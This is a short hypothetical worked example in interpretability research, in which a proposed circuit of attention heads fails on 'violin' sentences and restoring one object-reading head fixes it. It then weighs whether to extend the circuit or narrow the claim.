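Suppose the circuit still picks Tom with 94 of the 100 matched patch inputs and under mean ablation. Putting the real MLP layer back lowers the divergence only to 1.7. "Violin" is on the list. The network still chooses Laura in 19 of 20 rewordings, and the circuit rarely fails on other sentences with the same margin. Restoring one head that reads the object makes the circuit choose Laura, and it also makes the circuit choose the right name in 40 of 50 new violin sentences.

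These results count against the list of heads. The researchers could add the missing head and test the larger circuit on new sentences, or narrow the claim to exclude violins. If putting the real MLP layer back had removed the divergence instead, they could have kept the 26 heads but would have needed to retrain the transcoder.
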